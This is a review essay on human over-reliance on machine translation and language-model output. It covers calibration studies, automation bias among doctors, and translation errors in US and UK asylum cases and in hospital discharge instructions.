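Readers can understand every word of a language model's answer in their own language and still not know whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge such answers. Their 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

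The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities, which participants did not see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". These figures are more useful than the token probabilities of a translated sentence, because several wordings of a translation may be correct.

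People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants' stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between people's confidence and the model's "the calibration gap".

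A second measure tests whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. It is how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the explanations scored only 59% or 60% and had little idea which answers to distrust.

People overestimated the models' accuracy partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone with a fair impression of a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high on this set. This does not affect the second measure, because a person can overestimate every answer's chance of being right and still rank the right answers above the wrong ones.

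### Longer answers and more careful wording

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The longest GPT-3.5 versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right from wrong. Their score for telling right from wrong was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, and the researchers found statistical evidence of no real difference between the two.

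Length therefore misleads readers much as fluency is thought to. It is easy to see and feels informative, but in these experiments it had no useful connection with accuracy. The researchers suggest that training may encourage long explanations, because developers train models on people's preferences and people tend to prefer detailed answers. They also suggest that a model that has already written its answer will go on to write text that fits it. The experiments did not test either hypothesis.

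An answer's wording strongly affected people's confidence in it. They were least confident when it began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's own probability, the researchers kept only the existing responses in which it happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the standard explanations.

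Judging the model's answers more accurately did not help participants make better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's probability did not raise participants' accuracy, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to correct it.

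Readers might have put the same doubt to good use if the experiment had let them consult reference books or a colleague. The models are also several generations old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind. The central finding about readers may still hold, since errors do not become easier to recognise when there are fewer of them.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

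The experiments distinguish two meanings of "overtrust": believing an output too readily and acting on it for lack of anything better. Steyvers and colleagues measured belief directly and found it too high, but their participants also kept following the models even when the wording had made them suitably doubtful. Among museum visitors with little Spanish, the evidence points more towards a lack of alternatives, although people who believed every word would have behaved much the same when forced to choose between two pictures. The visitors' steady confidence does not settle the matter either, because someone who was completely taken in would be just as confident with a misleading translation as with an accurate one.

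The evidence that smooth wording itself causes belief is weaker. The 2018 experiment suggests that disfluency lowers trust, but its disfluent example was also hard to understand. Work on coloured print suggests a small effect at best, and the larger effect of repetition may have causes other than fluency. Steyvers and colleagues did not vary fluency, since all their explanations were in good English. If smooth wording does create belief, these studies cannot show whether that is because easy reading feels like truth or because readers have learned that smooth translations are usually accurate. Unkelbach's training experiments support the second explanation, but only for coloured print and repetition.

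Some acceptance of wrong output can also be explained without psychology. If a reader knows that a system is right 98% of the time and checking takes a lot of work, she may reasonably accept everything it produces, including every error. Participants in these studies were not told how often the system was right, so it is hard to say how much trust would have been justified. This uncertainty does not apply to trained reviewers who have the source in front of them and can read it, but they miss errors too.

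An experiment could test these explanations by showing people the same mistranslations in smooth and clumsy English, telling them the system's error rate, and letting them pay a small fee to consult a human translator. If people consulted the translator less often when the English was smooth, fluency itself would be misleading them. If they consulted the translator equally often for both versions, and often enough to catch most of the errors, much of the over-reliance in the museum would have come from having nobody to ask.

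## Why people assigned to check output miss errors

Even reviewers who can read both the source and the output miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts a mistaken diagnosis from software. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, if a translation tool underlines the sentences most likely to be wrong, a reviewer who checks only those will miss a dropped "not" in a sentence the tool left unmarked.

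Either omission errors or commission errors can be more common. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which includes a systematic review, cites two aviation studies in which commission errors were more frequent. In another study, people made omission errors 55% of the time and no commission errors.

### Attention, trust and shared responsibility

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, base their explanation mainly on attention. People monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not fix this. They argue that automation bias depends partly on similar lapses. A reviewer can therefore have both the source and the output open and still not compare them properly. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) note in *Automation bias in electronic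 prescribing* that people can look at the evidence without seeing the error.

People also base their trust in a system on its record. A reviewer who has compared 200 sentences and found no errors has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and may read it less carefully. Goddard thought misplaced trust was possibly the strongest cause of over-reliance. Lyell and colleagues point out that more accurate aids increase automation bias, so reviewers may become less watchful as machine translation improves.

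Psychologists have also suggested that people put less effort into a task when they share it with a machine, as they sometimes do when they work in a group. A translator may assume that the software got the numbers right, while the manager who bought it assumes that the translator checks them. If so, making one person accountable for the result should help, but the evidence is mixed. Holding people accountable made them more vigilant in two studies that Goddard reviewed. In another, it had no effect, although people who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

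Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Goddard's review offers slightly more encouraging evidence on training, which helped in one study but not in another.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Goddard pooled four studies that compared people who received incorrect computer advice with people who worked without it. Three involved electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and the fourth involved nurses checking orders for drug infusions. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). People made wrong decisions in 231 of 427 cases with the advice (54%) and in 172 of 407 without it (42%). The cases were hard, and most people who erred with the advice would probably have erred without it.

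Other studies recorded people's answers before and after they saw the advice. In the four that Goddard found, 6% to 11% of decisions changed from right to wrong. The advice could still improve accuracy overall. In Friedman's 1999 study, for example, 6% of diagnoses changed from right to wrong, but 12% changed from wrong to right.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Software advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

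Figures such as 7% are low partly because they count every decision, including those where the advice was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives results for wrong advice alone. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

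Those suggestions were only category labels, so automation bias can occur without fluent text. The same review calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes the bias worse, but it found no studies that had tested this directly.

### Doctors who consult language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model). Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians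 who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the second group's recommendations were unaltered, so the drop on the three cases with altered recommendations was probably larger than the average drop across all cases.

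Automation bias explains only part of the difference, because no group worked without ChatGPT. A doctor who spotted every planted error would still have had to solve those three cases without ChatGPT's help, and might have scored below a colleague who had good advice on all six. All the doctors in the trial were trained, so it cannot show whether the training helped. NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap", but the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice, not its fluency.

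*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design that separates these effects better. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

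In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35%), or only 2.3% of all 736 decisions.

The physicians also rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 where they thought none did. Being swayed by the citations was usually sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But the numbers of cases are small, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

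Chanda and colleagues had the physicians commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, which may have protected them from deferring to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes separate research in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual tasks such as looking for weapons in images of luggage. Peltier and Becker (2016) found that people detected a target twice as often when it appeared in half of the trials as when it appeared in a tenth.

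People who seldom find what they are searching for may give up sooner, and may also want stronger evidence before they report it. Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable, because the same clue is less likely to indicate an error when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer notices an odd phrase of a kind that is ten times as common in wrong translations as in right ones. If half of all sentences are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is 91%. If only 2% are wrong, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 10 to 49, which is a 17% chance. A reviewer who stops only for probable errors would read past the phrase in the second case. But when a missed error could harm a patient, a 17% chance is enough to justify spending a minute to check.

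Haste accounts for some misses too. In one set of visual searches, people caught mistakes when the researchers let them correct their last response.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to reading. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) found that people also often missed rare hazards in brief, changing road scenes, so the effect is not limited to still images. In an email security experiment, which was closer to a reviewer's work, people handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages.

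Checking a translation differs from both tasks. A luggage screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, whereas a misleading translation looks like any other sentence until someone compares it with the source, which probably makes it harder to find. But a translator who works through a text sentence by sentence has less opportunity to stop early than someone scanning an image. The effect probably exists in translation review, but its size there can't be estimated from the visual experiments.

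One remedy from visual search would be easy to try on text. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that, in three experiments with 125 adults, the low-prevalence effect fell dramatically when people had to pick out the item most similar to the target every time, whether or not a target was present. A reviewer could name the most doubtful sentence on every page, even when the page seems correct. She would then at least have to consider where each page might be wrong before passing it.

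### Translators who correct machine output

Professional translators who post-edit machine output know both languages, which is a good reason to expect them to catch errors, as the museum visitors with good Spanish did. But half of the messages in that experiment contained planted errors, and the researchers asked about the quality of each translation. A post-editor may read dozens of accurate sentences between serious errors, usually on a deadline.

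Post-edited text can also be very good. Briva-Iglesias cites research by Brewster and colleagues in which post-editing medical documents matched or beat professional translation alone and took much less time. This is strong evidence that human review is more than a formality. But Briva-Iglesias's review also lists clinically important omissions and "mistranslations hidden by fluent output" among the main dangers of written medical translation.

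In the 2026 WMT evaluation, post-edited translations had roughly one major error in every three segments, only slightly more than human translations. Not all of these errors would have misled a reader, and the counts do not show whether the post-editors overlooked an error in the machine translation, noticed it and left it, or introduced it themselves.

Researchers could test whether fluency hides errors even from people able to check for them by asking professional translators to correct smooth and clumsy versions of the same mistranslations.

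### How many errors remain after review

The number of errors that remain after review depends on the number of sentences N, the share with a harmful error p, and the share of those errors that reviewers catch c:

errors remaining = N × p × (1 − c)

Suppose an organisation machine-translates 10,000 sentences and 200 of them (2%) contain a harmful error. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, 80 remain, and if they catch 30%, 140 remain. The last column of the table gives the chance that a 100-sentence document still contains a harmful error after review, assuming errors occur independently. All the rates are invented for illustration.

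| Sentences with a harmful error | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors remaining in 10,000 sentences | Chance of at least one in a 100-sentence document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 200 | 87% |
| 2% | 30% | 140 | 76% |
| 2% | 60% | 80 | 55% |
| 1% | 20% | 80 | 55% |

In the bottom row, the machine makes half as many errors, but the reviewers have come to trust it and now catch only 20% of them, so as many errors reach readers as before. If the reviewers still caught 40%, 60 errors would remain and the new machine would be an improvement. An organisation that changes its translation software therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate again, for example by planting known errors in the text they check.

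A second reviewer helps less when the errors the first one missed are hard for every reviewer to spot. Suppose that half of the 200 errors are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while the other half are fluent and each reviewer catches only 20% of those. The first reviewer catches 120 errors, or 60%, and the 80 left are all fluent. The second reviewer catches 16 of these, so 64 reach the reader. If each reviewer instead caught a random 60% of the errors, only 32 would remain.

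## Errors in asylum and immigration cases

An error that gets past a reviewer can do particular harm in an asylum case. Few applicants can prove what happened to them, so officials judge their honesty partly by comparing what they said at different times. A file may hold an application form, a written statement, interview records and letters from witnesses. On appeal, a judge may also hear the applicant in person. If two of these accounts differ, the official may conclude that the applicant made something up.

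### Why small differences count

A difference of a few words can lead a judge to find an account inconsistent. In one appeal that reached Britain's Upper Tribunal, a man had written in his statement that police from Alexandria came to his home. He later said they were from national security. The judge called this "a clear inconsistency that goes to the core of the Appellant's account". The decision did not depend on translation, but a translation that put "police" for "security officers" would have created the same contradiction.

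An applicant can also lose supporting evidence because of doubts about its translation. A judge in another Upper Tribunal case had noted that no translator had vouched for the accuracy of the applicant's documents. In a 2026 case, an appellant argued before the Upper Tribunal that a judge had given no weight to any of the supporting documents because of "limited errors of translation in only some of the documents".

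American officials also look for such differences, according to Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators that works with migrants. In a Rest of World article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, she said her group often saw officials "pointing to small technicalities on asylum applications".

A contradiction is weaker evidence of lying when the translation may have caused it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants are lying, and that half of the liars contradict themselves, compared with 10% of the truthful applicants. Contradictions then appear in the files of 100 liars and 80 truthful people, so an applicant whose file contains one has a 56% chance of lying. Now suppose that mistranslation adds a contradiction to a fifth of the files that had none. The totals rise to 120 liars and 224 truthful people, and the chance of a lie falls to 35%. These figures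 are invented, but the problem is general. An official who does not know about the translation errors will still assume the chance is 56%.

### The statement in which "I" became "we"

The technology news site Rest of World reported the best-known case in 2023. A Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan applied for asylum in the United States. She said in her interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to describe other people with her, and a judge rejected her claim over the discrepancy. Mirkhail, a translator from Respond, later reviewed the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

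Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* adds that the tool changed every "I" in the statement. That would have made the error harder to spot, because a statement that uses "we" throughout is internally consistent and contradicts only the interview. If the statement had switched between "I hid in the cellar" and "we hid in the cellar", a careful reader might have questioned the translation.

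The judge could see that the English statement disagreed with the English record of the interviews, but only someone who could read the Pashto original could tell that the translation was wrong. Believing the translation also meant disbelieving the woman, whereas in most of the experiments described earlier, people who relied on a wrong output simply believed something false.

Fluency's role is less clear. Broken English might have prompted the judge to ask who had translated the statement, but the judge may have accepted the English for a simpler reason, such as not knowing that software had produced it. The account also comes from a translator who worked on the case. American asylum files are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the claim had other weaknesses.

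### Other cases in the United States

The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported similar failures in September 2023. Its list of everyday errors, carried in The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), includes names translated as months, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. A wrong date is harder to spot than a name turned into a month because it looks normal. If a form puts an arrest in March but the applicant said May at interview, the official sees two conflicting accounts.

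The Guardian reported on Respond's cases in the same month. In one, a survivor of domestic violence called her abuser "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but which many Spanish speakers also use for their father. "My boss beat me" is good English and believable, but it turns abuse within a family into abuse at work. The difference could matter legally, because an asylum claim depends on who harmed the applicant and why.

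In some of the reported failures, fluency played no part and the people involved could tell that communication had failed. Koren described a case in which lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time (Taipei Times, 2023). Another of Respond's clients, a Portuguese speaker from Brazil, spent months in US custody without adequate access to an interpreter or proper medical care.

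Errors can enter a case at several points. *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of the Guardian's report, says US immigration authorities use machine translation because they lack human translators. The Department of Homeland Security had said it would provide human translators to applicants with limited English, but it did not always do so. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* says government contractors and aid organisations use machine translation too, and singles out translations of Pashto and Dari, Afghanistan's two main languages, as full of errors. Many applicants use the software themselves because they cannot pay for a translator, and Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* notes that an application can involve hundreds of documents. Barring officials from using machine translation would not prevent errors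 in the documents that applicants translate themselves.

One translator with Respond estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation. Such problems do not necessarily lead to a refusal. The estimate is also one person's recollection, and people who seek out a crisis translator are more likely than other applicants to have had trouble with a translation, so the rate among all Afghan applicants could be well below 40%. But the estimate leaves out mistranslations that nobody noticed, and the overall rate cannot be worked out from it.

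Nearly all of these American cases come from Respond. Its translators read both languages and see the documents, so they are well placed to find errors. But Respond also provides human translation and campaigns against unsupervised machine translation, which gives it a reason to publicise the worst examples. The Guardian and Rest of World both report the Afghan woman's statement, so there are fewer cases than articles. The cases are good evidence that mistranslation can endanger a claim, and that in at least one case it probably led to a refusal. But nobody has counted how many applicants rely on machine translation, so the cases cannot show how common such errors are. The translations are also several years old, and software has improved since, though less for languages such as Pashto than for Spanish.

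### A witness letter translated with ChatGPT

British judges have begun to deal with the same question in cases where the applicant is the one relying on the translation. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) discusses a recent example, *AA v SOSHD*, in which a man appealed to the First-tier Tribunal against the Home Office's refusal of his protection claim. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying that he had known the man in Egypt and that the man belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood.

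YR first told the judge that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or to use "more neutral wording". When asked about this, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to check that the English meant the same as the Arabic.

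In its decision of 5 October 2026, the tribunal did not rule on whether a ChatGPT translation deserves less weight, because nobody argued that it did. The judge recorded that the Home Office's representative had not argued this, given that a person had been involved in the translation. The representative objected instead that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his political activity. The judge criticised the appellant's solicitors for filing the letter without noticing the stray sentence, and thought it unfortunate that YR had not made a signed witness statement.

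The judge discovered the use of ChatGPT only because someone forgot to delete its closing offer. Without that offer, the same letter, with the same errors if any, would probably have raised no questions. The offer of "more neutral wording" also suggests a risk specific to chatbots. A witness's choice of words is part of the evidence, and a chatbot that makes his letter more neutral may change how certain he sounds or how much he claims to have seen. The letter may then contain stronger or weaker claims than the appellant's testimony, even if both men are honest.

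YR's daughter could at least compare the two versions, but a relative of a witness is not an independent translator.

### The Home Office's pilot of interview summaries

Errors can also enter a British case through the tool that summarises interview transcripts for caseworkers. Some transcripts run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office tested the tool in two asylum offices in 2024, over two eight-week periods. In the first period, 60 decision-makers used it and 15 did not, and in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Those with the tool took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript. The Home Office puts the saving at 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

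Specialists checked every summary before decision-makers saw it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. Because decision-makers worked only with the remaining summaries, the pilot could not show how often they would have caught the errors in the removed ones.

The evaluation found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. Quality checkers passed a similar share of decisions in both groups, and did not blame the tool for any that they failed. But the evaluation does not give the sample size, and there is now good reason to doubt the checks. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a later report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, shows that routine checks rated 51% of decisions satisfactory in the year to March 2025. Senior caseworkers who carried out a second layer of checks rated only 28% satisfactory. The two samples may have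 differed, but a measure this uncertain could easily miss a modest effect of the tool.

The Home Office interviewed 11 users to look for over-reliance, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because someone who misses an important fact that a summary left out won't know they missed it. The survey evidence is also thin. The Home Office reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but it had only 26 responses, so that was probably six people.

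Some users also complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. References would have helped users check statements more quickly, but would not have helped them find omissions.

### What happened after the rollout

The tool went into use on 27 April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October after a six-month investigation, compiled what had become known about it since then from parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns for the Home Office to suspend the tool, but most of the report's figures come from the Home Office.

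*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that from April to July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, passing 139 and failing 45 (22%). The specialists may have flagged the other 19 for another look without failing them. Failed and flagged summaries went to a second review, which covered 56 and failed 30. Open Rights Group contrasts these results with the 9% from the pilot.

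| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for failing a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |

The 15% is the 30 summaries that failed the second review divided by all 203. It is probably the fairer figure to compare with the pilot's, because the second reviewers passed nearly half of the summaries they checked. If the sample was random, the true rate would be between about 11% and 20%, still higher than in the pilot. But the Home Office has not shown that the sample was random, and the two sets of reviewers applied different tests.

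The newer test is more lenient in one respect. According to Illingworth, the specialists score each summary on five criteria, including whether it leaves out the most important facts in the interview. A summary cannot fail because of a low score on that criterion alone. A reviewer could still decide that a summary with a serious gap was not useful, but one that reads well and covers most of the claim might pass even if it omits the one fact the claim depends on.

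Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that this percentage rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Whatever the total, 203 summaries are enough to roughly estimate the error rate if the specialists chose them at random. The more serious problem is that checking a sample does not protect the applicants outside it. In the pilot, specialists removed every bad summary they found before it reached a decision-maker. If the live failure rate is 15% and there were 70,000 summaries, about 10,000 would have failed the same test, and nearly all of them would have gone to caseworkers unscreened.

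Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Many people who notice an error will not bother to report it, so the Home Office cannot rely on the inbox to measure how often the tool fails. For the same reason, the count does not show that caseworkers missed the errors they did not report.

### Whether reading the transcript is enough

In response to these concerns, the government says that the tool does not make decisions. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament in April that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim. Norris (2026) also said in *Asylum* that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. In October a Home Office spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to help them navigate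 interview records and policy information.

This rule is a real safeguard against omissions if staff follow it, but it does not require them to compare the summary with the transcript, as Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*. Illingworth also sees a conflict between the rule and the time saved. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the record. That goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read a long transcript faster without skipping any of it. The pilot did not measure whether staff read the transcripts faster or read the summaries instead.

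If the official who decides a claim also conducted the interview, she may remember a fact that the summary omits. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of decision-makers said that their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, a name that suggests this arrangement. The protection will be weaker when weeks pass between the interview and the decision, or when another official takes over the case.

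Working conditions make careful checking less likely. Of the decision-makers who answered the survey, 84% thought senior managers put quantity of work first, and only 2% thought managers put quality first. Most also said two hours was too short for a thorough interview.

Applicants are the people most likely to notice a missing fact. They can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August that officials do not specifically tell applicants about the use of AI. If a summary omits a threat that an applicant described at interview, the applicant may learn only from the refusal letter that the official gave it no weight. Even then, the applicant could not tell whether the summary had left the threat out or the official had read about it and dismissed it.

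### Unapproved tools and outside scrutiny

Some officials have used unapproved AI tools. Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the summer 2025 survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones in their interviews or decisions. The inspectors did not report whether any of this had led to a wrong decision, but their findings show that a count of errors in the official tool would not cover all the generated text in asylum files.

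Outsiders have had little chance to examine the official tool either. In June 2026 Britain's information regulator allowed the Home Office to withhold details of how it had evaluated the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The department has promised to publish updated evaluations. The chief inspector may also look at the tools next year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), his office has asked Open Rights Group for more information but will not confirm what it plans to inspect. An inspection with access to the files could compare a sample of refusals with the summaries and transcripts to find out how often a fact missing from the summary was also missing from the official's reasons.

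## Errors in medical translation and medical records

Researchers have counted translation errors in hospital documents, though nobody has done so across asylum files. Most of the hospital research concerns discharge instructions, the written advice patients receive on which medicines to take at home, which symptoms to watch for and when to come back.

Khoong and colleagues (2019) ran emergency department instructions through Google Translate and checked the translations sentence by sentence. The software translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors that could have harmed a patient appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese. If such errors occurred independently, a ten-sentence sheet would have an 18% chance of containing at least one in Spanish and a 57% chance in Chinese.

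In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers of seven languages to judge translations of 20 common phrases. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian.

### Machine and professional translation in Seattle

Neither set of figures shows how often a professional translator would have made a serious mistake. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued to families. They split the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators scored the machine and human versions of each section without knowing which was which, and the same translator always scored both.

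The machine versions came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation model. The hospital's informatics leaders had preferred it to a language model because they worried about hallucinations. The researchers called an error clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| | Sections with such an error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with such an error: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
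|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

By this standard, 20 of the 34 professionally translated Chinese instructions contained at least one clinically impactful error. Only one translator scored each section, so the rates depend partly on how strict that person was. The difference between machine and professional translation within a language is more reliable, although the scorers may sometimes have recognized machine translations by their clumsy wording.

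In Spanish, the machine and the professional translators each had ten sections with serious errors. Those sections came from eight machine-translated instruction sheets and four professionally translated ones. The difference could be due to chance, but 34 sheets are too few to rule out that machine translation doubles the share of Spanish sheets with a serious error.

Some errors were easier to notice than others. In instructions for parents to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding, one translation called it a "test tube." A parent who had been using the tube for weeks might work out the meaning. In another translation, a warning about changes in sensation after surgery became a warning about "changes in poetry." The phrase is fluent, but so absurd that few readers would believe it.

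The omission in a child's action plan was harder to notice. In the original, "Yellow Zone: I do not feel good" was followed by an instruction to take rescue medicines. The translation kept the first sentence but dropped the instruction. A parent could not tell from the remaining sentence that the advice was missing.

### Errors the family can see and the doctor cannot

In the Seattle results, machine translation scored lower for fluency than for adequacy on the five-point scales in all four languages, which complicates the idea that it is more fluent than accurate.

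| | Machine fluency | Professional fluency | Machine adequacy | Professional adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 | 4.20 | 4.61 | 4.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 | 3.70 | 3.82 | 4.36 |
| Chinese | 3.02 | 3.91 | 4.23 | 4.72 |
| Somali | 2.08 | 3.79 | 2.59 | 4.45 |

The Somali text scored 2.08 for fluency, low enough that a Somali-speaking parent would often have noticed that something was wrong, but the English-speaking clinician who printed it would not have.

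A parent who notices that the translation is faulty still doesn't have the missing advice. She may have to phone an English-speaking hospital to get it, or she may put the sheet aside. The average scores also do not show whether the sections with serious errors were the least fluent. The Chinese machine translations scored 3.02 for fluency, but over half of the sections contained a clinically impactful error, and some of those errors may well have been in sentences that read normally.

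### Why studies of language models disagree

Other studies tested general language models on similar texts. *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) examined personalised instructions in one language. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) covered six languages. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested those two systems and Microsoft Copilot.

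| | Systems | Texts | Main results without human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | GPT-4o | Personalised children's instructions | Spanish comparable to professional translation |
| Brewster and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 free-text children's instructions | Spanish and Bengali comparable to professional translation; Chinese and Arabic generally lower; Armenian and Somali worst |
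| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Emergency department instructions | At least 90% of sentences accurate in Spanish and Chinese; about 89% (ChatGPT-4) and 80% (Google) in Russian |
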